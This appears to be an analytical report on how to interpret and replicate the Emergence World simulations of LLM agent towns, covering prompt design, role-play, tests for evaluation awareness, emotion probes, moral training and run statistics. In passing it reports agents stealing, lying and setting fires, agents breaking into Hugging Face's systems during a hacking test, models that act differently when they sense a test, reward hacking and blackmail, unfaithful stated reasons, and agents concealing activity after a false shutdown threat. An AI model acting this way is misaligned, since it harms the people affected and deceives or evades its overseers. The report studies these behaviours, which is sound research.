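| An emotion at the end of each turn | A compulsory phrase of two or three words for the agent's emotional state | Make the phrase optional, or ask for one about the agent's task |
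| An explanation of the vote | A diary, with an instruction to record thoughts and experiences | Ask for a list of actions without reasons |
| Statements of deep conviction | A store called the soul, meant for "existential truths" | Remove the store |

An agent could assign a relationship label without the other agent's agreement. The label then appeared in every later prompt, so one early choice could keep a romance going. The prompt also told agents to hug, kiss and flirt, and to show strong feelings through physical actions. None of this forced Mira and Flora to become a couple. Agents in the Claude town had the same 20 labels to choose from but used only five, while those in the mixed town used 12.

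Agents had to name a mood to end a turn properly, and the prompt offered "quietly content" and "mildly annoyed" as examples. A log full of moods therefore shows that agents followed the instruction, and is weaker evidence of emotion than the number of moods suggests. The moods could still be informative if they predicted later behavior. For example, an investigator could check whether agents that reported shame after a fire set fewer fires over the next few days than agents that reported satisfaction.

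Another instruction barred agents from mentioning their internal tools, inner workings or personality in speech or thoughts, which made role-play harder to detect. An agent that chose the romantic label because it suited its character was not allowed to say so, so the lack of such an admission in its diary is not evidence that its feelings were genuine.

Sympathetic behaviour can also be scripted. In the mixed town, Lovely, one of the two Claude agents, called a bricklaying tool 47 times to build a five-column monument to dead residents. Lovely had been assigned to preserve the town's history and create rituals, so the monument may reflect its role rather than mourning. A monument built by the resource strategist would be harder to explain by its assigned role.

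### Role-play as the rival explanation

In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds propose describing a chatbot's behaviour as the performance of a character. A language model has learned from human text how different kinds of people talk and act. Given the start of a conversation, it produces what a fitting character would say next. On this account, we can call the character jealous or frightened without claiming that the model is.

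They illustrate the idea with a game of twenty questions. A person picks an object and keeps it in mind, but a model can answer every question consistently without having picked one. If a user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that final answer, the model may name a different object that also fits its earlier replies.

An investigator could do the same with Mira's diary by restoring the town to the moment before the last entry and having the model write that entry 100 times. If 30 entries expressed regret about the fires, 30 blamed Flora and 40 defended what Mira did, the published entry would be one of several ways to continue the same history, and it would be hard to argue that Mira already regretted the fires before it wrote about them. If 95 entries expressed regret, the regret would follow reliably from what came before. That would still not prove remorse, because the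 model could be completing a familiar plot with one obvious ending.

Live Science repeats a description of the episode as a "Bonnie and Clyde"-style crime spree, and the comparison shows why role-play is a strong explanation. Two lovers lose faith in the authorities, burn the town hall, quarrel and part, and one dies after a farewell. Once the opening events are in an agent's memory, the model can continue a story that human writers have finished many times. Role-play also explains behaviour that scarcity does not, since the fires earned no credits and the vote ended Mira's existence. The arson tool was even worded as if each agent were playing a character.

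But role-play can explain almost any outcome after the event. If Mira had defended the fires to the end, role-play would have explained that too, because the unrepentant outlaw is as familiar a character as the repentant one. The explanation is testable only if it predicts how behaviour will change when the story changes.

Role-play does not make an agent safe. A fire closes a building for four hours whether the agent that set it is angry or performing anger. Shanahan and colleagues point out that an agent playing a character that wants to survive could do serious harm if it can act on the world.

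### Changing the story while keeping the payoffs

In a reframing test, the investigator keeps the actions and payoffs the same but changes the story and the names. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) did this with people in *The Name of the Game*, where participants played a prisoner's dilemma under one of two names. About a third cooperated when the researchers called it the Wall Street Game, and about two-thirds when they called it the Community Game.

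Lorè and Heydari (2024) applied a similar test to language models in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models and the Role of Game Structure versus Contextual Framing*. They gave three models four two-player games, each set in several social situations, such as diplomacy, business or friendship. GPT-3.5's choices depended heavily on the situation and showed little strategic reasoning. GPT-4 and Llama 2 responded to both the situation and the structure of the game. These models are now old, but the result shows why an investigator can't assume that a model will behave the same way in two stories with the same payoffs.

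People have emotions, and their behaviour still changed with the name of the game. So if a new story changes an agent's behaviour, the story was one of the causes, but this does not show that the agent has no emotional states. It counts against the narrower claim that the agent was responding only to the harm it had done or suffered.

To test this narrower claim, the investigator should also keep the story and change its consequences. VIDRAFT_LAB's *Did the Civilization Emerge, or Was It Recited?* describes CIVOS, a benchmark that does something comparable for simulated civilisations. In paired experiments with 40 random starting points, agents discovered much less when the designers made prior knowledge unusable, and did worse still when that knowledge was misleading. This suggests that much of their apparent progress came from the models' prior knowledge of human history. The benchmark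 measures discovery, but its design would also work for crime and remorse.

For Mira, the investigator could run four versions of the town. In the workplace version, agents are building managers, fire becomes an emergency closure, and the romantic label becomes "shift partner". In the coded version, the prompt uses neutral codes but states plainly that an action forces residents out for four hours and stops them recharging. The last version keeps the lovers and the fires, but the fires harm nobody and every agent can see this.

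| Version of the town | If Mira continues a familiar story | If Mira responds to the harm it does |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Regret and a farewell | Regret after fires that hurt residents |
| Workplace story | Conduct follows the conventions of a workplace story | Regret after closures that hurt residents |
| Neutral codes | Little sign of guilt or drama | Fewer harmful actions once the damage is clear |
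| Original story, harmless fires | Regret and a farewell, as before | Little regret |

The last row is the most informative because the two explanations predict opposite results there. If Mira wrote the same remorseful diary after fires that hurt nobody, the plot alone would be enough to produce the remorse. The investigator should also measure behavior in every version, since an agent in the coded town may not use emotional language because nothing in its prompt encourages it.

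### Agents that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human baseline was 0.92. The score is the probability of rating a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing would score 0.5.

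Agents in Emergence World had plenty of clues that their town was not real. Their prompt described it as an "agent civilization" with secrets beyond it, and they could search the internet. Akkil and colleagues report that agents recognised that other "worlds" existed and tried to interact with them. The paper presents this as unanticipated, but it also means the agents may not have treated the town as real.

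Recognising a test could explain why agents in the all-Claude town never used the tools for violence, theft or arson. A model that suspects it is being tested may avoid obvious offences but take less care over conduct it doesn't expect anyone to check. Recognising a simulation could also encourage crime, if a model concludes that burning a simulated library hurts no one. In Masumori and Ikegami's grid trials, two models attacked less when told that they were players in a game. Investigators therefore can't assume that such recognition always makes agents behave better or always makes them behave worse.

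To check whether agents recognize that they are in a test, an investigator can save an agent's prompt just before it acts, give it to a separate copy of the model, and ask the copy whether this is a test. The copy's answer never reaches the simulation, whereas asking the agents during the run would suggest the idea to them. The investigator can do this for thefts, fires and comparable moments when an agent held back. If the agents that held back were usually the ones whose copies identified a test, recognizing the test would be a plausible cause of their restraint.

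This comparison alone would not establish the cause, because a model that notices more may also be more careful in general. To find the cause, the investigator has to vary the clues, for example by removing the platform's name and the references to other worlds. If offences rise in the more realistic version, some of the earlier restraint depended on the clues, and zero offences in the original town would be a poor guide to how the same model would behave in real work.

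### Three different claims about emotion

Someone who says that Mira felt guilty may mean that Mira reported guilt, that something inside the model worked like guilt, or that there was an experience of guilt. Each claim requires different evidence.

**The agent reports an emotion.** An investigator can establish this directly from the log. Diary entries, moods and messages all count, as long as the investigator records what question or instruction produced them. The claim is only about what the agent wrote, so it holds even if the agent was playing a part.

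**A claim that a model's internal state works like an emotion** requires evidence that the state influences several kinds of behaviour, including some that the text does not ask for. Guilt in people, for example, can lead them to apologise, avoid repeating an act, repair the damage or accept a loss. Researchers have several ways to look for evidence of a comparable state in the model's activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of its network as it processes text.

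- A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations from labelled examples, such as passages with and without guilt. It computes a score w·h + b, where h is the list of activations and w and b are numbers learned from the examples. A high score means that the activations resemble those from the guilty passages.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns without such labels. It rewrites the activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary of patterns, h ≈ Σ aᵢdᵢ, with most of the weights aᵢ equal to zero. Researchers then examine what kinds of text activate each pattern.
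- Steering adds a chosen pattern to the activations during a run, so that h becomes h + αv. If more of the "guilt" pattern v makes the agent set fewer fires, the pattern affects behaviour and does not merely accompany it.

The simplest comparison is prompting, in which the investigator tells the agent that it feels guilty and observes what changes. But the instruction also gives the model a character to play, so this test can't distinguish an internal state from acting.

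A probe meant to detect Mira's guilt may respond to any text about guilt, including someone else's confession that she is reading. The investigator should test it on passages in which another agent is guilty and Mira is not. Steering also needs a control, because a large enough change to the model's activations in any direction can disrupt the model and reduce everything it does, including arson. Adding random patterns of the same size would show whether this is happening.

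*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Anthropic researchers, found internal patterns that correspond to emotion concepts and apply across many contexts. These patterns influenced the model's preferences and how often it resorted to blackmail, flattery or reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task). The researchers call these "functional emotions" and say they do not imply subjective experience.

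This is much better evidence than a diary, because the researchers changed the internal state and observed the effect on conduct. But it doesn't rule out role-play, because a model may use the same patterns to represent a character's fear and to decide what a frightened character does next. The researchers also found that the patterns track the emotion relevant at the current point in the text. If remorse works this way, it might last for days in an agent like Mira only because notes about the fires are repeatedly added to its prompt.

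Nobody has shown that anything similar happened in Emergence World. The platform uses commercial models through their vendors' interfaces, so outside researchers can't read or change the models' activations. They could rerun the town with an openly available model, but the result would apply to that model rather than to Gemini.

Neither diaries nor activations can settle whether an agent feels the emotion it expresses, because people disagree about what would count as evidence of experience in a machine. The head of Microsoft AI argues in Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO* that AI agents feel nothing and are "internally hollow". He objects in particular to using Claude's statements about itself as evidence. Anthropic trained Claude on a document that treats Claude's moral status as uncertain, so Claude may be repeating what it learned when it expresses the same uncertainty.

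The objection is a good one, and it applies to any model whose developer has shaped how it describes its feelings. If a developer trained a model to deny having feelings, the denials would be just as uninformative. The objection therefore removes a source of evidence, but it doesn't support the conclusion that no AI system feels anything. For that, he relies on the disputed claim that consciousness may arise only in living systems.

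An investigator can study why Mira voted for its own removal without settling whether Mira felt anything. If a state that works like guilt caused the vote, changing that state should change the vote.

### Guilt written by the designers

A claim that an agent has learned morally implies more about its behaviour than a claim that it has an emotion. Moral learning here means a lasting change in conduct that extends to new situations and continues after the incentive that produced it is gone. An agent that stops stealing only while the town fines thieves has learned about the fines, which doesn't meet this definition. It would meet the definition if it also stopped cheating its neighbours in other ways and still behaved this way after the town abolished the fines.

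Mohammadi and Yavari added a mechanism to DECIDE-SIM, their simulation with a forbidden power grid. The mechanism gives the agent internal states, which they describe in terms of guilt and satisfaction, and uses these states as feedback on the agent's choices. They report that it significantly reduced transgressions and increased cooperation.

This shows that designers can improve agents' conduct with feedback about right and wrong, but it is poor evidence that the agents learned anything moral. The designers decided which acts should produce guilt, and the feedback was part of the script in the runs where conduct improved. By this report's definition, the improvement is a scripted artefact if it disappears when the designers remove the feedback.

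The investigator could switch off the feedback mechanism after six of the 13 turns. If the agents returned to the forbidden grid, the feedback had restrained them without producing a lasting change. If they stayed away, the investigator could give them a different way to harm people, such as diverting medicine instead of electricity, and see whether the restraint carried over.

The investigator could also rename guilt as "index A" and tell the agents that high values are undesirable. If the agents behaved just as well, they were probably following an ordinary instruction to keep a number low. If only the word "guilt" worked, they were drawing on descriptions of guilty people in their training text. Neither result would show that the agents had acquired a conscience, though both would be useful to a designer who wants fewer transgressions.

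### Training with moral rewards

Training can produce a more durable change because it alters the model itself. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained language-model agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with rewards based on two ethical theories. They used a version of Google's Gemma 2 with about two billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

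Suppose two players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. A selfish player does better in any single round by defecting, because it earns 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector.

A utilitarian reward gives the agent the sum of both players' points. The total is 6 if both cooperate, 4 if one does and 2 if neither does, so cooperating raises the agent's reward by 2 whatever the other player chooses.

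A deontological, or duty-based, reward penalises the agent for defecting against a player that cooperated in the previous round. If the designers add this to the ordinary payoffs, a penalty above 1 point outweighs the immediate gain from betraying a cooperator. The agent can still defect without penalty against a player that has just defected. An agent trained for the common good, by contrast, should keep cooperating with a defector.

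Tennant and colleagues found that training with moral rewards could make an agent unlearn a selfish strategy. The change was in the model's weights, so it did not depend on a reminder in the prompt. Some of the moral strategies also carried over to other two-player games with different payoffs. These results meet part of the definition of moral learning.

It is less certain how far what the agents learned extends beyond these games. The games offer two choices and a small table of payoffs, whereas an agent in a simulated town has to notice that an action would harm someone before any duty can apply. An agent may also have learned something narrower than a moral rule, such as a preference for one of the two action labels. Swapping the labels would detect this, as would a game in which the action that usually counts as cooperation lowers everyone's payoff, since an agent trained on the common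 good should then avoid it.

The last part of the definition, survival after the loss of the reward, can mean two things. The first is that good conduct continues after training ends and moral rewards stop, which may happen only because the weights no longer change. The second, which is more demanding, is that it continues through further training with selfish payoffs. A test of this would measure how long the moral strategy lasts, compared with an agent that never received moral rewards. Few habits would survive such training indefinitely, but a slower decline would show that the earlier training had some lasting effect.

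Mira's case can't meet these conditions as published. Any moral learning during the run had to depend on the agent's notes. An investigator could place two copies of Mira, with her memories from just before the vote, in a new town with new neighbours and a new grievance, and remove the entries about regret from one copy. If the copy with those entries also avoided theft and deception, the remorse would have had a general effect on its conduct. If it avoided only arson, it might just be following a note about fires.

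### How far to trust an agent's reasons

The reason an agent gives in its diary for an act may not be what produced the act. Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested for this problem in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one experiment, they gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. This pushed the models towards choosing A on new questions, and they often produced plausible arguments for the wrong answer without mentioning the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% across 13 tasks. The models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, are several generations old, but experimenters can still use the method on any agent by introducing a known influence and checking whether the agent's explanation mentions it.

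Human observers also disagree when they infer motives from the same events. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The New Indian Express' *Questions we aren't asking of AI* (2026), the agents' motive was to steal the answers because that was easier than solving the problem. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, read the transcripts and reported in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked.

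What a developer should do depends on the purpose of the attack. If the agents were trying to get the answers, moving the answers out of reach would remove the reason for the attack. If they were trying to learn how the scorer worked, a clear description of the scoring might help more. Transcripts can show what an agent looked for and what it did when it found it. If an agent opens the scoring code and ignores the answers, those actions are evidence of its aim, whatever it writes about them.

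An investigator can test Mira's explanation in the same way. Mira wrote in its diary that removal was the only way left to preserve coherence. The investigator could restore the town to the day before the vote and offer another way, such as a new name and role that the town has already approved. If Mira accepts the offer in most repeats, its stated reason helps to predict what it does. If it still votes for removal and writes a new justification, the reason probably did not cause the vote. Deleting the earlier diary entries in another set of copies would show whether they influenced the decision, since an agent that reads its own explanations may act on them.

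## Repeating the simulation

Two simulated towns with the same script, model and resources will develop differently, because a language model's answers vary and small differences build up. So an investigator who sees less violence after deleting a sentence from the prompt needs repeated runs to know how much violence varies when nothing changes. Repeats by other people can also catch mistakes that the original researchers would make again.

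### Three ways to repeat a study

**Re-analysis** means counting again from the released logs, without running a new simulation. It can expose a wrong total or an overly broad definition. In Emergence World, it could settle which of the conflicting crime totals for the mixed town is right, but it can't show whether a second run would turn out the same way.

Re-running the simulation with the original software, prompts and models shows how much the outcome varies from one town to the next, but it also repeats any mistake in the software. If a bug makes agents lose energy twice as fast as intended, it will do so in every new town.

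**Rebuilding** means that another team writes new software from the published description. This takes the most work, but it can reveal that a result depends on a detail nobody thought important.

In *Replication, Replication and Replication* (2003), Bruce Edmonds and David Hales rebuilt a well-known model in which agents carry a numerical tag and help others whose tags are close enough to their own. Cooperation had spread in the original model even though agents could not remember who had helped them. The replication drew attention to a rule that required agents to help anyone with an identical tag. Groups of near-copies cooperated because the rule gave them no choice. Cooperation largely disappeared once agents could refuse, so in this report's terms much of it was a scripted artefact.

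### Aligning two models

Researchers worked out standards for this kind of comparison long before language-model agents existed. In *Aligning Simulation Models* (1996), Robert Axtell, Robert Axelrod, Joshua Epstein and Michael Cohen tested whether Sugarscape could reproduce Axelrod's model of how culture spreads. In Axelrod's model, neighbours on a grid are more likely to interact if they share traits, and interacting makes them more alike. The grid eventually settles into one or more regions, each with a uniform culture.

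Axelrod's program picked an agent at random for every step, so some agents acted more often than others, while Sugarscape gave each agent one turn per round. A short description could easily omit differences like this, but the researchers had to consider whether they affected the number of regions.

They distinguished three degrees of agreement, which apply to simulated towns as follows:

- **Numerical identity:** the new program produces exactly the same numbers. A repeat of the Gemini town would have 683 crimes again.
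- **Distributional equivalence:** over many runs, the two programs produce ranges of results that statistical tests cannot tell apart. The totals might run from 400 to 900 in both.
- **Relational equivalence:** the results stand in the same relation to one another. Gemini towns might always have more crime than Claude towns, for example, even if both totals change.

Numerical identity is unrealistic for agents that run on a vendor's servers with settings that let their answers vary. Distributional equivalence is a sensible goal when re-running the simulation with the same models. With a rebuilt town or a newer model, relational equivalence may be the most we can expect.

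With only a few runs, it is too easy to claim that two programs produce the same distribution of outcomes. Suppose each program produces three towns, and all three from one program are more violent than all three from the other. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six towns are the most violent, so a two-sided rank test gives a p-value of 2/20, or 0.10. This is the lowest p-value the test can give with six towns, so it cannot find a significant difference at the usual 0.05 threshold. The investigators should state in advance how large a difference they would accept, and then run enough towns to show that the true difference is smaller.

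### Describing a model so that others can rebuild it

The ODD (Overview, Design concepts and Details) protocol is a standard format for describing agent-based models. Volker Grimm and colleagues introduced it in *A standard protocol for describing individual-based and agent-based models* (2006) and later revised it. The protocol's seven elements are applied to Emergence World in the table.

| Element | What a description of Emergence World would cover |
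|---|---|
| Purpose and patterns | Which questions the town should answer, and what would count as a realistic result |
| Entities, state variables and scales | Ten agents with four needs and a credit balance; more than 40 locations; 15 days |
| Process overview and scheduling | Who acts when, and what happens if two agents act at once |
| Design concepts | What agents can sense, how they adapt, where chance enters |
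| Initialisation | Three credits each, empty memories and neutral relationships |
| Input data | Weather, news and internet pages |
| Submodels | The exact rules for losing energy, recharging, theft, fires and grants |

Emergence is one of the protocol's design concepts. Under it, modellers state which results arise from what individuals do and which the rules impose more or less directly. Designers who do this before a run have to say, for instance, whether they expect fighting because the prompt includes a promise of influence for it.

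ODD was written for agents whose rules a modeller can state completely. Nobody can state a language model's rules, so the description has to record the model and everything that reached it:

- The exact model version, the dates of the run and the numerical value of every setting.
- The complete text sent to the model at each turn. A template shows where memories go but not which memories an agent read before it attacked.
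- The rules by which the software chose which memories and tools to show.
- The model and prompt behind every background program. In Emergence World, a stricter reviewer of blog posts would have made a peaceful route to influence harder and could have made punching more attractive.
- The outside material that agents read, including search results.
- Every failed request to the model, and what the software did next.

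Failed requests matter in Emergence World because agents constantly lose energy. Akkil and colleagues report that the software retried three times after an error. If a vendor's service stayed down for hours, agents might be unable to recharge, and a network fault could kill everyone in a town. Long gaps between an agent's actions would reveal this, so an investigator should look for them before blaming a model for its town's collapse.

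### Why the world is the unit

Suppose one agent in a simulated town of ten punches another, the victim hits back, and friends of both join in. By evening, all ten have committed an offence. This run provides one observation, that a fight spread, because there might have been no violence at all if the first two agents had never met. A researcher who treated the agents as independent would report that ten out of ten agents running on this model were violent.

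Statisticians measure this overlap with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which here is the share of the variation between agents that comes from differences between towns. With m agents per town, dividing the total number of agents by 1 + (m − 1)ρ gives the number of independent agents that would provide the same amount of information. For five towns of ten agents, if ρ is 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 50 agents provide about as much information as nine independent ones. If ρ is 1, they provide as much as five. Researchers can't estimate ρ from one town per model, because they need to compare towns that run the same model.

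Counting individual offences exaggerates certainty even more, because one offence can provoke another. If the 683 crimes in the Gemini town were independent events, the number of crimes would vary between repeated runs with a standard deviation of about 26. If each offence instead had a 90% chance of provoking one more, the crimes would occur in quarrels of ten offences on average. The 683 crimes would then represent about 68 quarrels, and the standard deviation would be about 114.

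The gap between the Gemini town's 683 crimes and the mixed town's 352 is about ten standard deviations if offences are independent, but about 2.4 if they cluster in quarrels. Even the lower figure assumes that all towns of one kind start quarrels at the same rate, and an early law or a popular peacemaker could easily change the rate for a whole town.

A simulation with many agents still needs to be repeated. A town of 1,000 may give steadier results than a town of ten, but its agents still share a history, and one rumour or law can affect them all.

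### How many worlds are enough

Suppose an investigator runs n towns and all of them end in the same way. Let p be the chance that a town ends differently. The probability that none of the n towns does so is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Towns, all ending alike | Upper bound on the chance of a different ending |
|---|---|
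| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |

Three identical endings are therefore compatible with a process that usually ends differently. The bound means only that the runs have not ruled out a different ending, not that one is likely. Even 30 peaceful towns would give little reassurance to a developer worried about a rare disaster.

An investigator comparing two versions of a town needs to run each several times. Even if every town with the original prompt collapses and no town with the edited prompt does, a two-sided p-value below 0.05 requires at least four runs of each. Results are usually less clear-cut, so more runs are needed. If the true collapse rates are 80% under one prompt and 30% under the other, about 15 runs of each would give a good chance of detecting the difference.

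Shorter runs are sometimes enough. Fighting broke out within hours in the Grok town, so running 30 Grok towns for one day each would give a useful estimate of how often that happens, using as many town-days as two full runs. But short runs can't show slow changes, such as whether agents begin to lie more in the second week.

Rerunning one town from a saved point shows what could have followed from that town's history, but finding out how towns differ in general requires running new towns.

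### What the repeated runs of Emergence World establish

Akkil and colleagues report consistent outcomes from "several" runs of each configuration. For each configuration, the chance of a different ending could still be as high as 63% if "several" means three, or 45% if it means five. These bounds hold only if the researchers would have recognised a different ending, which depends on how they classified the towns.

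They sorted the towns themselves, using five written categories, and gave each town the one that fitted best. The categories leave a lot of room for judgement:

- "Collapse" means that fewer than half of the original agents are still operating before the 15 days are over. By that definition the GPT-5-mini town, with no survivors, and the mixed town, with three, collapsed as well as the Grok town. The researchers gave the collapse label only to the Grok town.
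- The GPT-5-mini town received the label "dysfunction without governance", although the definition of that category requires an intact population.
- The mixed town's category is for towns that fit none of the others cleanly. Very different runs could share it, so consistency within this category means little.
- The Claude town received the label "stable deliberative governance", but its agents cast 98% of their votes in favour. The paper's own scale treats anything above 85% as rubber-stamping.

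Akkil and colleagues plan to replace their own judgement with a language model's and to report how well the two agree. Agreement would show that the categories are clear enough to apply consistently, but they could still be too broad. Publishing the number of survivors, crimes, votes and laws for every run would let readers judge for themselves how consistent the runs are.

Repeating the simulation would also show how typical the published runs are. The researchers present one "representative" run for each configuration, but which run is representative depends on the measure. In an invented example, five Gemini towns have 210, 340, 400, 683 and 900 crimes. The median is 400, but the town with 683 crimes might be closest to the average in votes and friendships. Choosing the run by a rule written beforehand, such as the median number of crimes, would prevent the researchers from picking a run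 because it has the most dramatic or tidiest story.

The paper concludes that outcomes cluster into a few distinct types instead of spreading along a continuum, but supporting this would take many more towns. Its evidence is five towns that each received a different label, and five points can't show clustering when each forms its own group. The claim would have real support if 50 towns with varied models and prompts fell into four or five groups with few in between.

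The other conclusion is that a town's first week may predict how it ends. The Grok and GPT-5-mini towns were already dead by the end of that week, so they had no later outcome to predict. The remaining towns ran different models from the start, so a forecaster could have predicted their endings from the model's name alone. A proper test would be to run perhaps 20 towns with the same model, build a forecasting rule from the first three days of ten of them, and see how well it works on the other ten.

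The researchers make no statistical claim about which model is best, and they describe their observations as illustrations rather than causal claims about the models. They chose cheaper models because of the cost of running ten agents for 15 days, and they warn that each vendor's flagship might behave differently. The study therefore does not support news reports that rank the models by safety.

### Obstacles to an exact repeat

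The paper lists prompts, environment settings and logs of the representative runs as its released materials, but the agents run on Emergence AI's internal framework. Outsiders can therefore re-analyse the published towns, but to run new ones they would need the company's help or their own platform. A team building its own would have to match how fast energy falls, the cost of recharging and the time between grants, since any of these could determine whether a town survives.

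The live feeds are easier to handle. Akkil and colleagues gave all five towns the same schedule of weather and news, which makes the comparison between them fairer. Recording the news and replaying it in a later run would keep its content and timing, whereas switching the feeds off would change the simulation. Internet searches are harder to replay, because agents in a new run will search for different things. One solution is to give every town the same stored collection of pages.

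The models are the most serious obstacle to repeating the simulation. The study identifies them by names such as "gpt-5-mini" and "gemini-3-flash-preview", and none of the four names includes a date. A vendor can change or withdraw the model behind such a name. Vendors can also change the default temperature and context length, so listing these settings only as "default" does not record the values the agents used.

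Akkil and colleagues say they will document the closest available successor when a vendor retires a model. That helps, but a successor is a new experimental condition. If a Gemini 3.5 Flash town had 50 crimes, nobody could tell whether Google had made the model more peaceful or whether the 683 crimes in the Gemini 3 Flash town were unusual for that model. A small model's successor can also be hard to choose, since GPT-5.5 is newer than GPT-5-mini but is not in the same low-cost line.

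While a vendor still offers both models, researchers can run several towns with each under the same script. These overlapping runs show how far the results shift because of the model, so later studies can account for it. Researchers can also include at least one model whose weights anyone can download and keep. An investigator could then repeat its towns years later, even if every commercial model in the study were no longer available.

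### Emergence World 2

The company began a second simulation on 29 June 2026, and the results were published on 15 September, according to HuffPost's Greek news report *Πείραμα με AI agents* (2026). On 6 July, while the simulation was running, Journal du Net published *Satya Nitta (CEO d’Emergence AI)* (2026), an interview with the company's chief executive. Its headline presents the project as a study of AI systems left to run in complete autonomy. However, the researchers deliberately disrupted the towns during this simulation, according to Barkley's Bloomberg report *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (2026).

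The disruptions included phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. According to *Нова притеснителна симулация*, a Bulgarian news report, one was a false claim that human lawmakers were preparing to shut down the agents' world.

| | Emergence World | Emergence World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 29 March to 14 April 2026, by the classifier's daily totals | 16 days from 29 June 2026 |
| Towns | Four with one model each and one mixed | Seven, each with one model |
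| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and versions of Claude, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral |
| Instructions to agents | Names, personality traits, roles and goals | Names, personality traits, roles and goals |
| Planned disruptions | None in the published set-up | Phishing, misinformation, a false shutdown threat |
| Grok town | All agents dead in about four days | Ended on day four |
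| OpenAI town | All agents dead within seven days | Ran for more than two weeks |

Some roles, including conflict mediator and resource strategist, appeared in both simulations. In the first, the conflict mediator had instructions to create conflict. If the designers kept that wording in the second, similar conduct in both simulations could come from the shared instruction.

The clearest repeated result is that the Grok town again ended on the fourth day. If one of the seven towns was going to fail and each was equally likely to, there was a one in seven chance that it would be Grok's. Chance is a weaker explanation because the day also matched and the earlier runs were reportedly consistent. The Bulgarian report attributes the ending to agents that failed to cooperate and ran out of energy. This suggests that violence was not the direct cause in the second simulation, so researchers have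 reason to check whether the first Grok town also died mainly because its agents failed to recharge.

The OpenAI town's early collapse did not recur. GPT-5.5 may plan better than GPT-5-mini, which would fit the view that the earlier agents were passive or incompetent rather than peaceful by choice. But the model, the date and the disruptions all changed between the two simulations, so the comparison can't isolate the model's effect. A town that kept running may also have lost some residents.

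Agents again lied, stole and voted to remove one another. Barkley reports that in one case agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and then voted to "kill" one of the group. To interpret this, an investigator has to know who introduced the false information. In their paper on the first simulation, Akkil and colleagues write that the platform can include an agent that sets out to deceive or impersonate others. If the researchers planted such an agent, they scripted the lie but not the other agents' belief in it or their vote.

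HuffPost reports that an agent named Mira chose to delete itself. An agent of the same name voted for its own removal in the first simulation, so HuffPost may have confused the old episode with the new study. If a second Mira did choose to delete itself in a new town, that would be important evidence that the role, the name or the prompt leads agents to do so.

HuffPost says each town in the second simulation had only one model. If so, the simulation could not retest the claim of normative drift across models, which still rests on the mixed town in the first simulation.

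#### Claims about secret language

The most widely reported new result is that agents began communicating in ways that human observers found hard to understand. GPT-5.5 agents shortened their messages and dropped grammar, while Gemini 3.5 Flash agents became wordy and used a lot of jargon. *Нова притеснителна симулация* quotes the chief executive, Satya Nitta, as saying that the company doesn't know why the agents communicate like this, but that there is clear evidence they are trying to be less transparent.

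A change in style doesn't prove that the agents were trying to hide something. In the first simulation, the prompt included a warning that empty talk would make agents lose energy and influence faster. If the second prompt kept this warning, agents had a reason unrelated to secrecy to write shorter messages. The warning can't be the whole explanation, since the Gemini agents wrote more. Their jargon could have grown because each agent read and imitated the others' earlier messages.

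Three further runs would help separate these explanations. The first would delete the warning about empty talk, the second would erase old messages so that agents could not copy their style, and the third would tell agents in the prompt that humans cannot read their messages. If agents were hiding their intentions from humans, they should write more plainly in the third run.

According to the Bulgarian report, Nitta's team considers Claude, GPT and Gemini the most advanced of the models, and these three also produced the most opaque messages. If opacity were unrelated to how advanced a model is, the same three would top both rankings by chance one time in 35. The Grok town ended too early for a fair comparison, and without it the chance is one in 20. Both figures hold only if the team decided which models were most advanced before it saw the messages.

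The same split could also reflect where the models come from. Qwen and DeepSeek are Chinese and Mistral is European, while the three models with the most opaque messages are American. The report presents the pattern both as an effect of capability and as a difference between regions, but the results from these seven towns can't separate the two. Doing so would require running the simulation with weaker American models and stronger Chinese ones.

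Barkley reports that after the researchers introduced the disruptions, agents gave in to social pressure, changed their language and tried to conceal their activities. Without matching towns that had no disruptions, we can't tell whether these changes would have happened over time anyway. The false shutdown threat also resembles a familiar plot, so agents that looked for ways to survive may have been continuing a story. A control town could receive equally surprising but harmless news, such as the closure of a museum.

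Repeating the simulation many times would take a lot of computation. According to the Bulgarian report, the original study used more than 850,000 calls to the models and nearly 50 billion tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write). That averages about 7 billion tokens per town, so running thirty towns for each of the seven models would take about 1.5 trillion. With the tokens they used, the researchers could instead have run one model seven times, or two models three times each. They would have had fewer models to compare, but a first estimate of how much towns differ by chance.

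### Repeatable results can still be wrong

If 100 towns with the same script all ended in violence, the result would be reliable, but it wouldn't show that agents would behave this way in other settings. Repetition alone also can't establish that the simulation is valid, meaning that it represents what its designers say it does.

Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg review this problem in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025). Critics have long complained that agent-based models are unrealistic and hard to check against data. Larooij and Törnberg found that many studies using language models, which seem to offer more realistic agents, test this realism only by asking whether the behaviour looks believable. In their view, even the most rigorous studies did not adequately show operational validity, meaning that a model's results are accurate enough for its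 intended use. They argue that language models may make the old problems worse, because nobody can inspect the rules that produce an agent's choices.

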